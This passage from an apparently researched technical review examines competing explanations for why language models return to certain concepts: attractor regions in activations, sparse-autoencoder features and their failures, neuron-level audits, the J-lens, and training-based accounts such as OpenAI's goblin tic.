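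Chytas and Singh define convergence by ordinary distance, but they chose their layers using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow from layer to layer, so two activations can become closer in direction while moving farther apart. For example, if two activations start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and later become (10, 5) and (5, 10), their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, but the distance between them grows from 1.4 to 7.1, which no contraction in the ordinary sense can produce. Each layer rescales its input, so direction may matter more than distance, but the hypothesis would then need to be restated in terms of angles.

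### Paraphrases of an identity document

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) is a more controlled study of clustering in the same model. Vasilenko took a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that defines an AI agent's identity, and wrote seven paraphrases of it. Vasilenko compared these with seven documents of similar length and format for other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach, by averaging each document's activations over all its tokens and then measuring cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

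At layer 24, the versions of the original were on average 0.0070 apart from each other and 0.0221 from the other agents' documents. Three stricter controls, which described different agents but had the same section headings and command names as the original, were still 0.0182 away. Vasilenko published the main experimental plan before collecting data, and the result held in another model, Gemma 2 9B. The experiment is good evidence that the clustering depends on content as well as layout.

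But the effect disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's activation instead of the average. At layer 8, the distances were then 0.234 among the versions and 0.238 to the other agents. This is a problem for the attractor view, because the model chooses its next token from the activation at the last position. Vasilenko's explanation is that this activation mainly encodes what should come next, while the document's content is spread across all the tokens. Averaging over about 1,600 tokens also brings texts with shared vocabulary closer together, and Vasilenko measured no layer before layer 8, so some of the clustering may come directly from the words.

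Paraphrases of one of the control documents clustered too, so Vasilenko regards clustering as a general property of paraphrases. Vasilenko claims only that the documents lie close together, and leaves open whether anything pulls them there.

The published distances give a reason to doubt this view. In Llama, the average distance among paraphrases of the same agent's document fell by 34% between layers 8 and 24, and their distance to documents about other agents fell by 15%. In Gemma, these distances fell by 23% and 30%, so documents about different agents converged proportionally more than paraphrases of the same one. At least in Gemma, the convergence over these layers was not specific to the concept.

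Theoretical work gives one reason to expect activations to converge in general. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) summarises research that models attention as a system of interacting particles that cluster over successive layers. But each particle represents a token in a single text, so the theory does not directly explain why activations from separate prompts about one concept would converge.

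### Steering with the mean

If regions govern what a model writes, moving an activation from one region to another should change the output. Chytas and Singh express this as adding λ(y − x) to the model's dynamics, where x is the current state, y is the target attractor and λ sets the strength. This push weakens as x approaches y and reverses if x overshoots. In their steering experiments, they instead added or subtracted y itself. With y = 10 and λ = 0.5, the equation would move a state of 20 down to 15, but adding y moves it up to 30. This is ordinary steering with a mean activation, and it could work just as well if the model had no attractors.

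For detoxification, the researchers averaged the activations of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracted this mean at every token the model generated. In results labelled as coming from Llama 2 7B, the toxicity score fell from 71.60 to 37.66. In-context vectors, a steering method that needs paired toxic and neutral sentences, lowered it to 39.54. They preserved the text better, scoring 65.97 compared with 61.27 for mean subtraction on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. Fine-tuning did worse than both methods on toxicity (49.94) and ROUGE (57.32).

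They tested code translation with solutions to 100 programming exercises in Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript. They gave the model a program in one language, with no instructions, and added the mean for another language at layer 19. The model then wrote the program in the second language. A language model judge rated these translations higher than those from several other steering methods, including one based on the difference between two means.

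Both experiments compare the mean with other methods of control, which is the right comparison for a practical tool. To support a claim about attractors, they would also need a comparison with vectors of similar size that are unrelated to the concept, and some evidence that the activation settles in the target region after the push.

A smaller experiment gives better support for regions. Chytas and Singh gave the model a number followed by an arrow and added the mean activation from examples of an operation, such as subtracting 2. On three-digit numbers, the model subtracted 2 correctly 43% of the time with a mean from three-digit examples, 27% with one from two-digit examples, and 19% with an average across different lengths. If a single direction represented "subtract 2" and had a simple additive effect, the average across lengths should not have performed worse than both specific means.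 It could perform worse if it fell between separate regions. The same pattern held for subtracting 1 and adding 2, though some of the differences were only a few percentage points.

For the unlearning experiment, Chytas and Singh used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model trained on all the authors must behave as if it had forgotten some of them. They stored the mean activation for each author to be forgotten and blocked any answer whose activation was similar enough to a stored mean, without moving the activations. In each cell of the table, the first number measures how well the model answers other questions (higher is better), and the second measures how closely its answers about the forgotten authors match the correct ones (lower is better).

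| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 |
| Blocking by mean activation | 62.67 / 0.48 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 61.34 / 19.54 |
| ECO | 62.57 / 3.32 | 62.57 / 7.62 | 62.35 / 6.94 |
| Gradient difference | 60.59 / 44.80 | 32.44 / 1.85 | 58.23 / 0.32 |

Blocking by mean activation was the best method for two authors, but ECO did better on both measures for ten or twenty. ECO uses a trained classifier to detect the forbidden subject and then adds noise to the prompt, so it needs both training and data about what the model should remember. Blocking by mean activation needs neither, which is an advantage when removal requests keep arriving. As evidence about mechanism, the experiment meets only the activity standard, since it shows that questions about each author produce recognisable activations.

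None of these experiments shows attraction in the sense of a concept appearing more than the input warrants, because a prompt about Gandalf should lead to Tolkien. A test of attraction would use prompts that only touch on the concept, such as one about an ordinary ring, and check whether their activations still move into the Tolkien region across the layers.

### Different layers, each applied once

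In the numerical example, the same function acts at every step. A transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a process of this kind non-autonomous. (When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the same function does act again and again, but on text rather than through the layers.)

Activations can still converge when the function changes from layer to layer. Suppose one layer applies 0.5x + 5 and the next applies 0.5x − 5. The starting points 0 and 20 go to 5 and 15, then to −2.5 and 2.5. The gap shrinks from 20 to 5, but neither point is near the functions' fixed points, 10 and −10, and a third layer could move both points elsewhere. Convergence at layer 24 may also be temporary. Chytas and Singh chose layer 24 out of 32, which implies that the groups are less distinct at the final layer by their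 own measure.

The layers may not be contractions either. Jaca and colleagues examined how each part of a transformer responds to small changes in its input. Attention and the feed-forward network made the changes larger, while normalisation (the rescaling step) and the residual connection (which carries the running total forward) counteracted this. Whether distances shrink therefore depends on the balance between these effects.

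Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven families of open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of them, including Llama 3, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

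When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing one, partly making up for it. This resembles the restoring force an attractor needs, but it responds to what the previous layer wrote and occurs on nearly all tokens, so it is not evidence of a special region for each concept.

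Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how much of a small change survives one layer. If the layer responds to a change by adding λ times that change, 1 + λ times the original is left. In layers where the opposing effect was present, they examined the 50 directions along which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. The values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so a change of size 1 almost disappears along some directions and grows to about 1.5 along others. These layers are therefore not contractions, which would shrink changes along every direction. They could still gather prompts about one concept if the prompts differ mainly along the directions in which changes shrink.

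### Pushing activations off course

The most direct test of an attractor is to push the state away and see whether it returns. Chytas and Singh did not run this test, but Fernando and Guitchounts ran something close to it in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions along which activations varied most and laid a grid over the plane defined by them. They then replaced the activation at a chosen layer with a point from the grid and tracked how the activation moved through the later layers.

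The path came back fairly close to its original course after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. It often ended up far away after replacements at layer 0, and the disruption was even greater at layer 31, the last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the behaviour as "akin to a pseudo-attractor". They caution that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

The researchers used a single prompt, a line of dialogue from the film *2001*, for all the replacements, and compared each altered path with the prompt's unaltered path. A return to the unaltered path could mean that the model has a region for the concept, or that most prompts follow a similar route through this plane. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could push the activation for a Tolkien prompt partway towards the *Star Wars* group and see which group it joined.

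Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did mix activations from different prompts in this way. They took the activations A and B after the first layer and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from the one A normally produces. If the model responded evenly, α = 0.2 would cause a fifth of the full change. For dissimilar prompts, the researchers instead found almost no change at first, then a sudden jump, then almost no change again. They call the flat parts stable regions.

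Randomly initialised models did not show this pattern. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. These stable regions are the best evidence for something like basins, because later layers largely cancel a moderate change to an activation, while a slightly larger change alters the output.

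However, the regions don't seem to correspond to concepts in Chytas and Singh's sense. One of the dissimilar pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Both are about a house on a street, but one calls for an adjective and the other for a phrase such as "a terrible state". Another pair differed only in whether a woman was phoning "her" or "him". By contrast, the change between a sentence about a cloud of mist and one about a cloud of dust was smooth, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that the two share a region. These examples suggest that the regions correspond more to the expected continuation than to the subject, so a model's activations could move to a different region at every word while the topic stayed the same.

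In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for basins across generated tokens. Akarlar ran 61 prompts repeatedly through Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 of them produced correct answers in some runs and false answers in others. Akarlar then copied an activation from one run into another run of the same prompt. Copying from a false run into a correct one produced a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer, while the reverse corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers occupy a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

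The evidence for this is weak. Each figure comes from 24 trials, and rerunning the prompts gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so most answers were false or unclear even without an intervention. The design includes controls for repairing answers but none for spoiling them, such as copying an activation from one correct run into another. Without such a control, the 87.5% could partly reflect how easily any disturbance spoils a correct answer. The runs had also already produced different first tokens, so the text also helped keep their answers different.

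### A region made of many features

A region and a set of features may be two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the relevant directions are at right angles and an SAE has a latent for each. The prompts about Gandalf and Mount Doom both activate "fantasy" at 3 and "Tolkien" at 4, but the first also activates "character" at 2 and the second "place" at 2. Their activations are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 apart. A prompt about Yoda that activates "science fiction" at 3, "Star Wars" at 4 and "character" at 2 shares only "character" with the Gandalf prompt, and their activations are about 7.1 apart.

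The Tolkien prompts form a group because they share two latents. Their mean activation has "fantasy" at 3, "Tolkien" at 4, and "character" and "place" at 1 each, so adding it to another activation steers with four latents at once. This may be why the mean works well as a steering vector. Deng and colleagues also found that groups of latents worked better than single ones when they swapped one country for another.

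A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained at one layer would show which latents the prompts share, but shared latents alone wouldn't show that activations are pulled toward a region. To test for that, researchers would need SAEs at several layers. If the layers draw prompts into a Tolkien region, the latents that differ between prompts, such as "character" and "place", should weaken with depth while the shared ones persist. Removing the "Tolkien" latent at layer 16 would be a stronger test. If the region is an attractor, later layers should restore that latent from the ones that remain. Researchers would have to remove it at every token, because attention could otherwise bring the information back from earlier in the prompt.

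The results would need careful interpretation, because a latent that is active at one layer may be gone by the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer often adds several candidate features and that the next layer, with more information from the context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in the number 1,808,202, for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", of which only one fits. An SAE trained at that layer would show all three. They haven't tested this, but it could explain why SAE latents are often active on text that has little to do with their labels.

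Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's opposition starts to weaken only when the previous layer's contribution is more than twice its normal size. A latent might therefore need to be clamped to an extreme value to overcome this opposition, whether or not the concept has a region of its own.

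## The view that sparse features are the wrong unit

Researchers hope that an SAE's latents will match concepts the model uses, but the training loss doesn't reward them for matching concepts or affecting the output. Critics argue that, in practice, a latent with a persuasive label may respond to a few words that often accompany the concept, cover only part of the concept, or steer the model no better than a much simpler method. Some have proposed other units, such as single neurons or directions chosen for their effect on what the model may say later.

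### Latents that follow cue words

A common way to find the latents for a concept is to compare texts with and without it, and keep the latents whose activity differs most. But the texts usually differ in other ways. For example, step-by-step reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "but", so a latent that only detects "wait" will separate reasoning from other text.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in six open models, including Google's Gemma 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning texts and general web text, relative to its spread.

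For each candidate latent, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary web text, at the start, spread throughout, or in place of random words. In other versions, they inserted two- and three-token sequences, or added the words that usually come before the tokens. If a latent represents reasoning, a few stray words should not make it much more active.

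Between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents became more active, depending on the combination, but that range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations from the three main models, 44% of candidates showed a large effect, 30% a medium or small one, and 26% a negligible one. Ma and colleagues classified each candidate by the strongest effect that any kind of insertion produced. This makes a small effect more likely to appear by chance, so the large effects are better evidence.

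The second test covered 248 of the latents that had not responded to insertion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated each latent and guessed what pattern the latent detected. It then wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to keep their meaning while avoiding the pattern. A passage without reasoning counted against the latent if it raised the latent's activity above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted against it if activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

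None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Zero out of 248 is a striking result, but the standard was very strict. An adversary with ten attempts might find exceptions to almost any label, including "coffee" or "Arabic script". Running the same search on latents with well-established labels would show how many of them meet the standard. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast, and allow that a model could represent reasoning across many latents at once.

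They offer a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to capture cue words better than reasoning. Suppose a cue has a strength of 1 along one direction. The reasoning also has a total size of 1, but it is spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles to one another, with 0.1 along each. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's penalty lowers every strength by 0.1, as in the earlier example of shrinkage. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, while the reasoning drops to zero in every direction. If the reasoning had been spread over only four directions, with 0.5 along each, it would have kept a strength of 0.4 in all four.

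The argument assumes a fixed dictionary, but a real SAE could learn a latent for any combination that comes up often. Still, the argument applies to any concept that models express in many different ways and that tends to appear alongside the same few words. Themes such as loneliness or spiritual awakening plausibly fit this better than the Golden Gate Bridge.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three highest-ranked latents from one combination, at twice each latent's maximum activation. They describe the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the two lowest scores suggest that steering damaged the answers in some general way. They are weak evidence of whether the latents represent reasoning.

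OpenAI's toxic persona latent also began as a candidate ranked by a difference in activity, but it then had to pass a steering test. Steering is a better filter, though a latent for a cue word can pass such a test too. If adding that latent makes a model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work because the word is in the text.

### Coffee and coffins

The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet relied on latents whose labels matched their effects. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated parts of that work on Llama 3.1 8B to test whether such latents are typical. It used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents each. Another language model had written the labels from texts that activated the latents.

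The basic results held up. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. Steering also worked as the label suggested. Other latents behaved less well:

| Published label | What activated the latent | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in three languages | Adding it changed a favourite drink from a margarita to coffee |
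| "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" | Words such as "grief" and "sorrow" | Adding it turned cheerful openings into sad stories |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography | Subtracting it removed "exposure" from a text about cameras |
| "references to coffee" (a latent in layer 29) | The token "coff", including in "coffin" | Subtracting it replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket" |

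The problem with the last two latents is their labels, not a failure of control. The layer-29 latent's effect on the funeral text is what one would expect if it were labelled "the letters *coff*". A labelling model that had seen more varied examples might have avoided the mistake. Still, anyone who relied on the published label to explain why a model kept bringing up coffee would have been misled.

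Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and measured how active all five latents were on each list. If the labels captured real differences, each latent should have been the most active of the five on its own list. By the researchers' normalised scores, this happened for two of the five lists, when chance would give one. The latent labelled as being about wine and coffee was mainly active after "cup of" or "drank". It responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.

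The effect of a given steering strength was also hard to predict. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "My favorite sport is", which it normally continued with baseball. Adding the layer's only tennis latent with a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only when they raised the coefficient to 2. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

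Some latents were active on almost all tokens. One labelled as about climate change was active on 96.67% of them. A latent this active would pass the activity test for nearly any behaviour.

Ronge and colleagues presented these as examples and did not measure how common such latents are. Their dictionaries were also about a thousand times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. So the stress test doesn't show that most latents are unreliable, but it does show that a label is a hypothesis. A researcher has to check it separately against what activates the latent and what the latent does to the output.

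### Absorption

Better labels would not help if the SAE had divided up the concepts badly. The best-known example is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because more specific latents encode the concept there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every word. They found latents that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but were inactive on some words that start with S, such as "short". On those words, a latent for the particular word also encoded its first letter.

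The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can rebuild the same activation with that latent alone at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ.

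The general latent must now not activate on "short". The SAE can achieve this by computing the latent's activation with the weights (1, −1), which give 1 on an ordinary S word and 0 on "short". The latent then looks like a clean "starts with S" latent with unexplained gaps.

Absorption makes removal tests harder to interpret. Suppose a model keeps mentioning the Eddystone lighthouse, and an SAE has one latent for lighthouses in general and another for the Eddystone. If the Eddystone latent has absorbed the general one, the general latent doesn't activate when the Eddystone comes up, so removing it changes nothing. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept of a lighthouse played no part.

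Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to solve the problem of absorption. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest dictionary might have a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", so the general latent has to fire on "short" too. This reduces absorption but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share SAEs, lists a collection of Matryoshka SAEs alongside SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so work on the method has continued.

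### Days of the week on a circle

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, along which a concept can only be stronger or weaker. Some concepts don't fit this format. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another.

A circle suits the days of the week because it puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. Each day is one-seventh of a turn from the next, so moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. When they changed the activation's position on the circle, the answers changed accordingly, so the models were using the circle to work out the answer.

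An SAE can rebuild this circle without loss from seven latents, one pointing at each day, but a list of active latents shows only that "Monday" is on. The order of the days is encoded in the angles between the latents' directions. The overlap is about 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Engels and colleagues found such circles partly by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. The dictionary was therefore useful, but the group of latents was the unit that explained the calculation.

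A region of the circle, such as the weekend, could therefore attract a model's outputs even if the model has no latent for "weekend". Someone studying one latent at a time would see this as separate attractions to Saturday and Sunday.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

These problems might be tolerable if SAEs could do something that methods needing less compute could not. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AxBench*, a benchmark that measures how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it, using two sizes of Gemma 2 and hundreds of concepts.

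In the steering test, each answer received a score from 0 to 2 based on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. Adding the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept averaged about 0.24, and using SAE latents averaged about 0.17. In the detection test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the difference of averages scored about 0.94 and SAE latents about 0.70.

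However, *AxBench* chose each latent by its published label. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent that best detected the concept in labelled examples, the detection score rose above 0.9, so much of that gap came from the labels. The choice of latent also matters for steering, because a latent that detects a concept in the input may not promote it in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, chose latents by their effect on the output and improved steering scores two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

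Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more discouraging result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled activations, did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team concluded that it should give SAEs lower priority in its research.

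Neither comparison measures how well SAEs explain a behaviour. A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to label, whereas OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona latent without labelling it in advance. But the DeepMind result suggests that SAE latents leave out, or scatter, some of the information about harmful intent that the original activations contain. If an SAE can lose part of a concept that researchers know to look for, it could also lose part of whatever makes a model return to a theme.

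### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has questioned whether SAEs were needed. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In an essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in large models have one main meaning, which researchers had failed to recognise.

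Cammarata's central example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he helped make it a textbook case of a neuron with unrelated meanings. He now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

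Cammarata explains such neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. A neuron in a language model might first respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

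Cammarata's main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

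He also went back to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them. With newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. The neurons have not changed, so the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard for what counts as one meaning, or both.

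Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the field's overall picture. A broad enough description can cover almost any collection of examples. "V shapes" is a good description only if it can be used to predict which new images will activate the neuron, and the dobermann and the snail are a start on that test. Auditing language-model neurons would require similar predictions about new text, checked by someone else.

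Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time would fully explain a model. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when a neuron for socks is also active. Similarly, a model might have a clear neuron for lighthouses and another for solitude, but its outputs might be drawn to lighthouses only when both are active.

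By the four standards, the audit is mostly about activity, since it covers what each neuron responds to. It doesn't show which neurons make a model return to a subject. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could study that question with units that the model itself uses, without worrying about absorption or what an SAE has failed to reconstruct.

### Directions for words the model might say

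Researchers usually label SAE latents and neurons by the text that activates them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the model's output instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses it to find directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text.

They first measure how a small change to the activation at one token would change the last layer's activations, both at that token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

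J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ at or after t

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at token t′. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's final scoring step produces a ranked list of words. Because J is averaged over contexts, the list reflects which words the activation generally tends to promote. If a direction raised the score for "bridge" by 3 in one context and by 0 in two others, its average effect would be 1, and "bridge" could appear on the list even in a context where the model was not about to say it.

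This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. When Gurnee and colleagues split real activations into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

That small part had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens. When they swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

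The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, which partly guarantees such a result. For a harder test, they derived directions another way, by recording the activation just before Claude answered the request "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the resulting direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swaps using only this portion succeeded in 59% of trials, while swaps using the rest succeeded in 5%, with both rescaled to the same size. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also prevented later layers from copying the new concept into the J-space.

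This is a serious problem for any method that is evaluated by how well it reconstructs activations, because a good score can hide the loss of the part that matters for a report. An SAE's squared error counts variance whether or not it affects the output. An SAE that reconstructed all of the remainder and none of the J-space part would explain 93% of one of these concept directions and miss most of what determined the answer. Real SAEs don't fail this badly, since latents like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge clearly affect what the model says.

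In the first of two experiments that bear on attraction, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and began its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without any implant, the most likely thought for it to name was "elephant". That word also ranked high in the J-lens at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. Nothing in the request calls for elephants, so this resembles attraction on a small scale. When the researchers added the direction for another word, such as "lightning", throughout the user's message, the model usually reported that word instead, without producing it earlier in the reply. So a concept can be present in the J-space for some time before it affects the output. To test whether the "elephant" direction caused the "elephant" answer, one would remove that direction and see whether the answer changed.

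In the second, the researchers asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. The J-lens showed "orange" while the model was copying a sentence about a painting. Merely mentioning a subject could have nearly as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model to ignore the subject produced much weaker readings, but still more than not mentioning it, which produced almost none. The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more.

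This is a plausible first step towards distraction, since material the model should ignore still becomes available for it to use. But distraction also requires that the material make the answer worse, and the experiment measured the J-lens reading rather than the answers. The criterion was also generous, because a trial counted as positive if the word ranked first at any layer and any position.

The J-space may also miss many causes of drift. In another test, Claude continued a passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but the word "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. Claude had used the word's part of speech without putting it into the J-space. Anthropic also reports that Claude could still converse normally with its J-space suppressed, although it lost its more complex abilities. If a model returns to a theme by continuing patterns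 in the text, the cause could lie mostly in automatic processing outside the J-space. In its basic form, the J-lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

### What would count against features in general

Most of these objections are to SAEs, and features could still be the right unit. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and other training methods can reduce it. Wrong labels can be replaced. The methods that outperform SAEs in *AxBench* include the difference between two average activations, which is a direction in activation space. The J-lens also uses directions in activation space, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these form a subset of the model's features. If Cammarata is right about neurons, features are easier to find than researchers thought.

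The circle of days counts against the stricter view that every feature is a single direction, but it is consistent with the looser definition that Barez and colleagues use, which doesn't require this.

Ma and colleagues' results could have wider implications, depending on why no latent passed. If the SAEs favoured cue words, a better dictionary might still contain a feature for reasoning. But reasoning may instead take a different form in each case, with no common core for any dictionary to find. A recurring theme in a model's conversations could likewise come from a different combination of features each time it appears. An explanation would then have to describe how the features interact, not just list them.

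A more radical possibility is that nothing inside the model represents the tendency at all. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the assumption that features are the right basis for understanding a model. An older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the possibility. The designer of one chess program criticises a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps predict the rival's moves, but no line of its code contains such a rule. The tendency comes from many other rules working together.

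A language model's preference for lighthouses could be similar. The model would have a feature that was active whenever lighthouses came up, and removing it would stop the model from mentioning them. But the reason the model chose lighthouses over windmills might be spread across thousands of small adjustments to its weights, none of which concerns lighthouses in particular. Explaining the preference would then require tracing it to whatever made those adjustments, because the feature would explain only how the model came to mention lighthouses.

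## The view that the explanation lies in training

If a preference comes from thousands of small changes to a model's weights, the training that made those changes may explain it better than anything in the finished model. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. On this view, a model overuses a concept because the examples contained it or because answers that used it scored higher.

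### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The best-documented case is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Unless users had started bringing up goblins more often themselves, this was attraction relative to earlier models.

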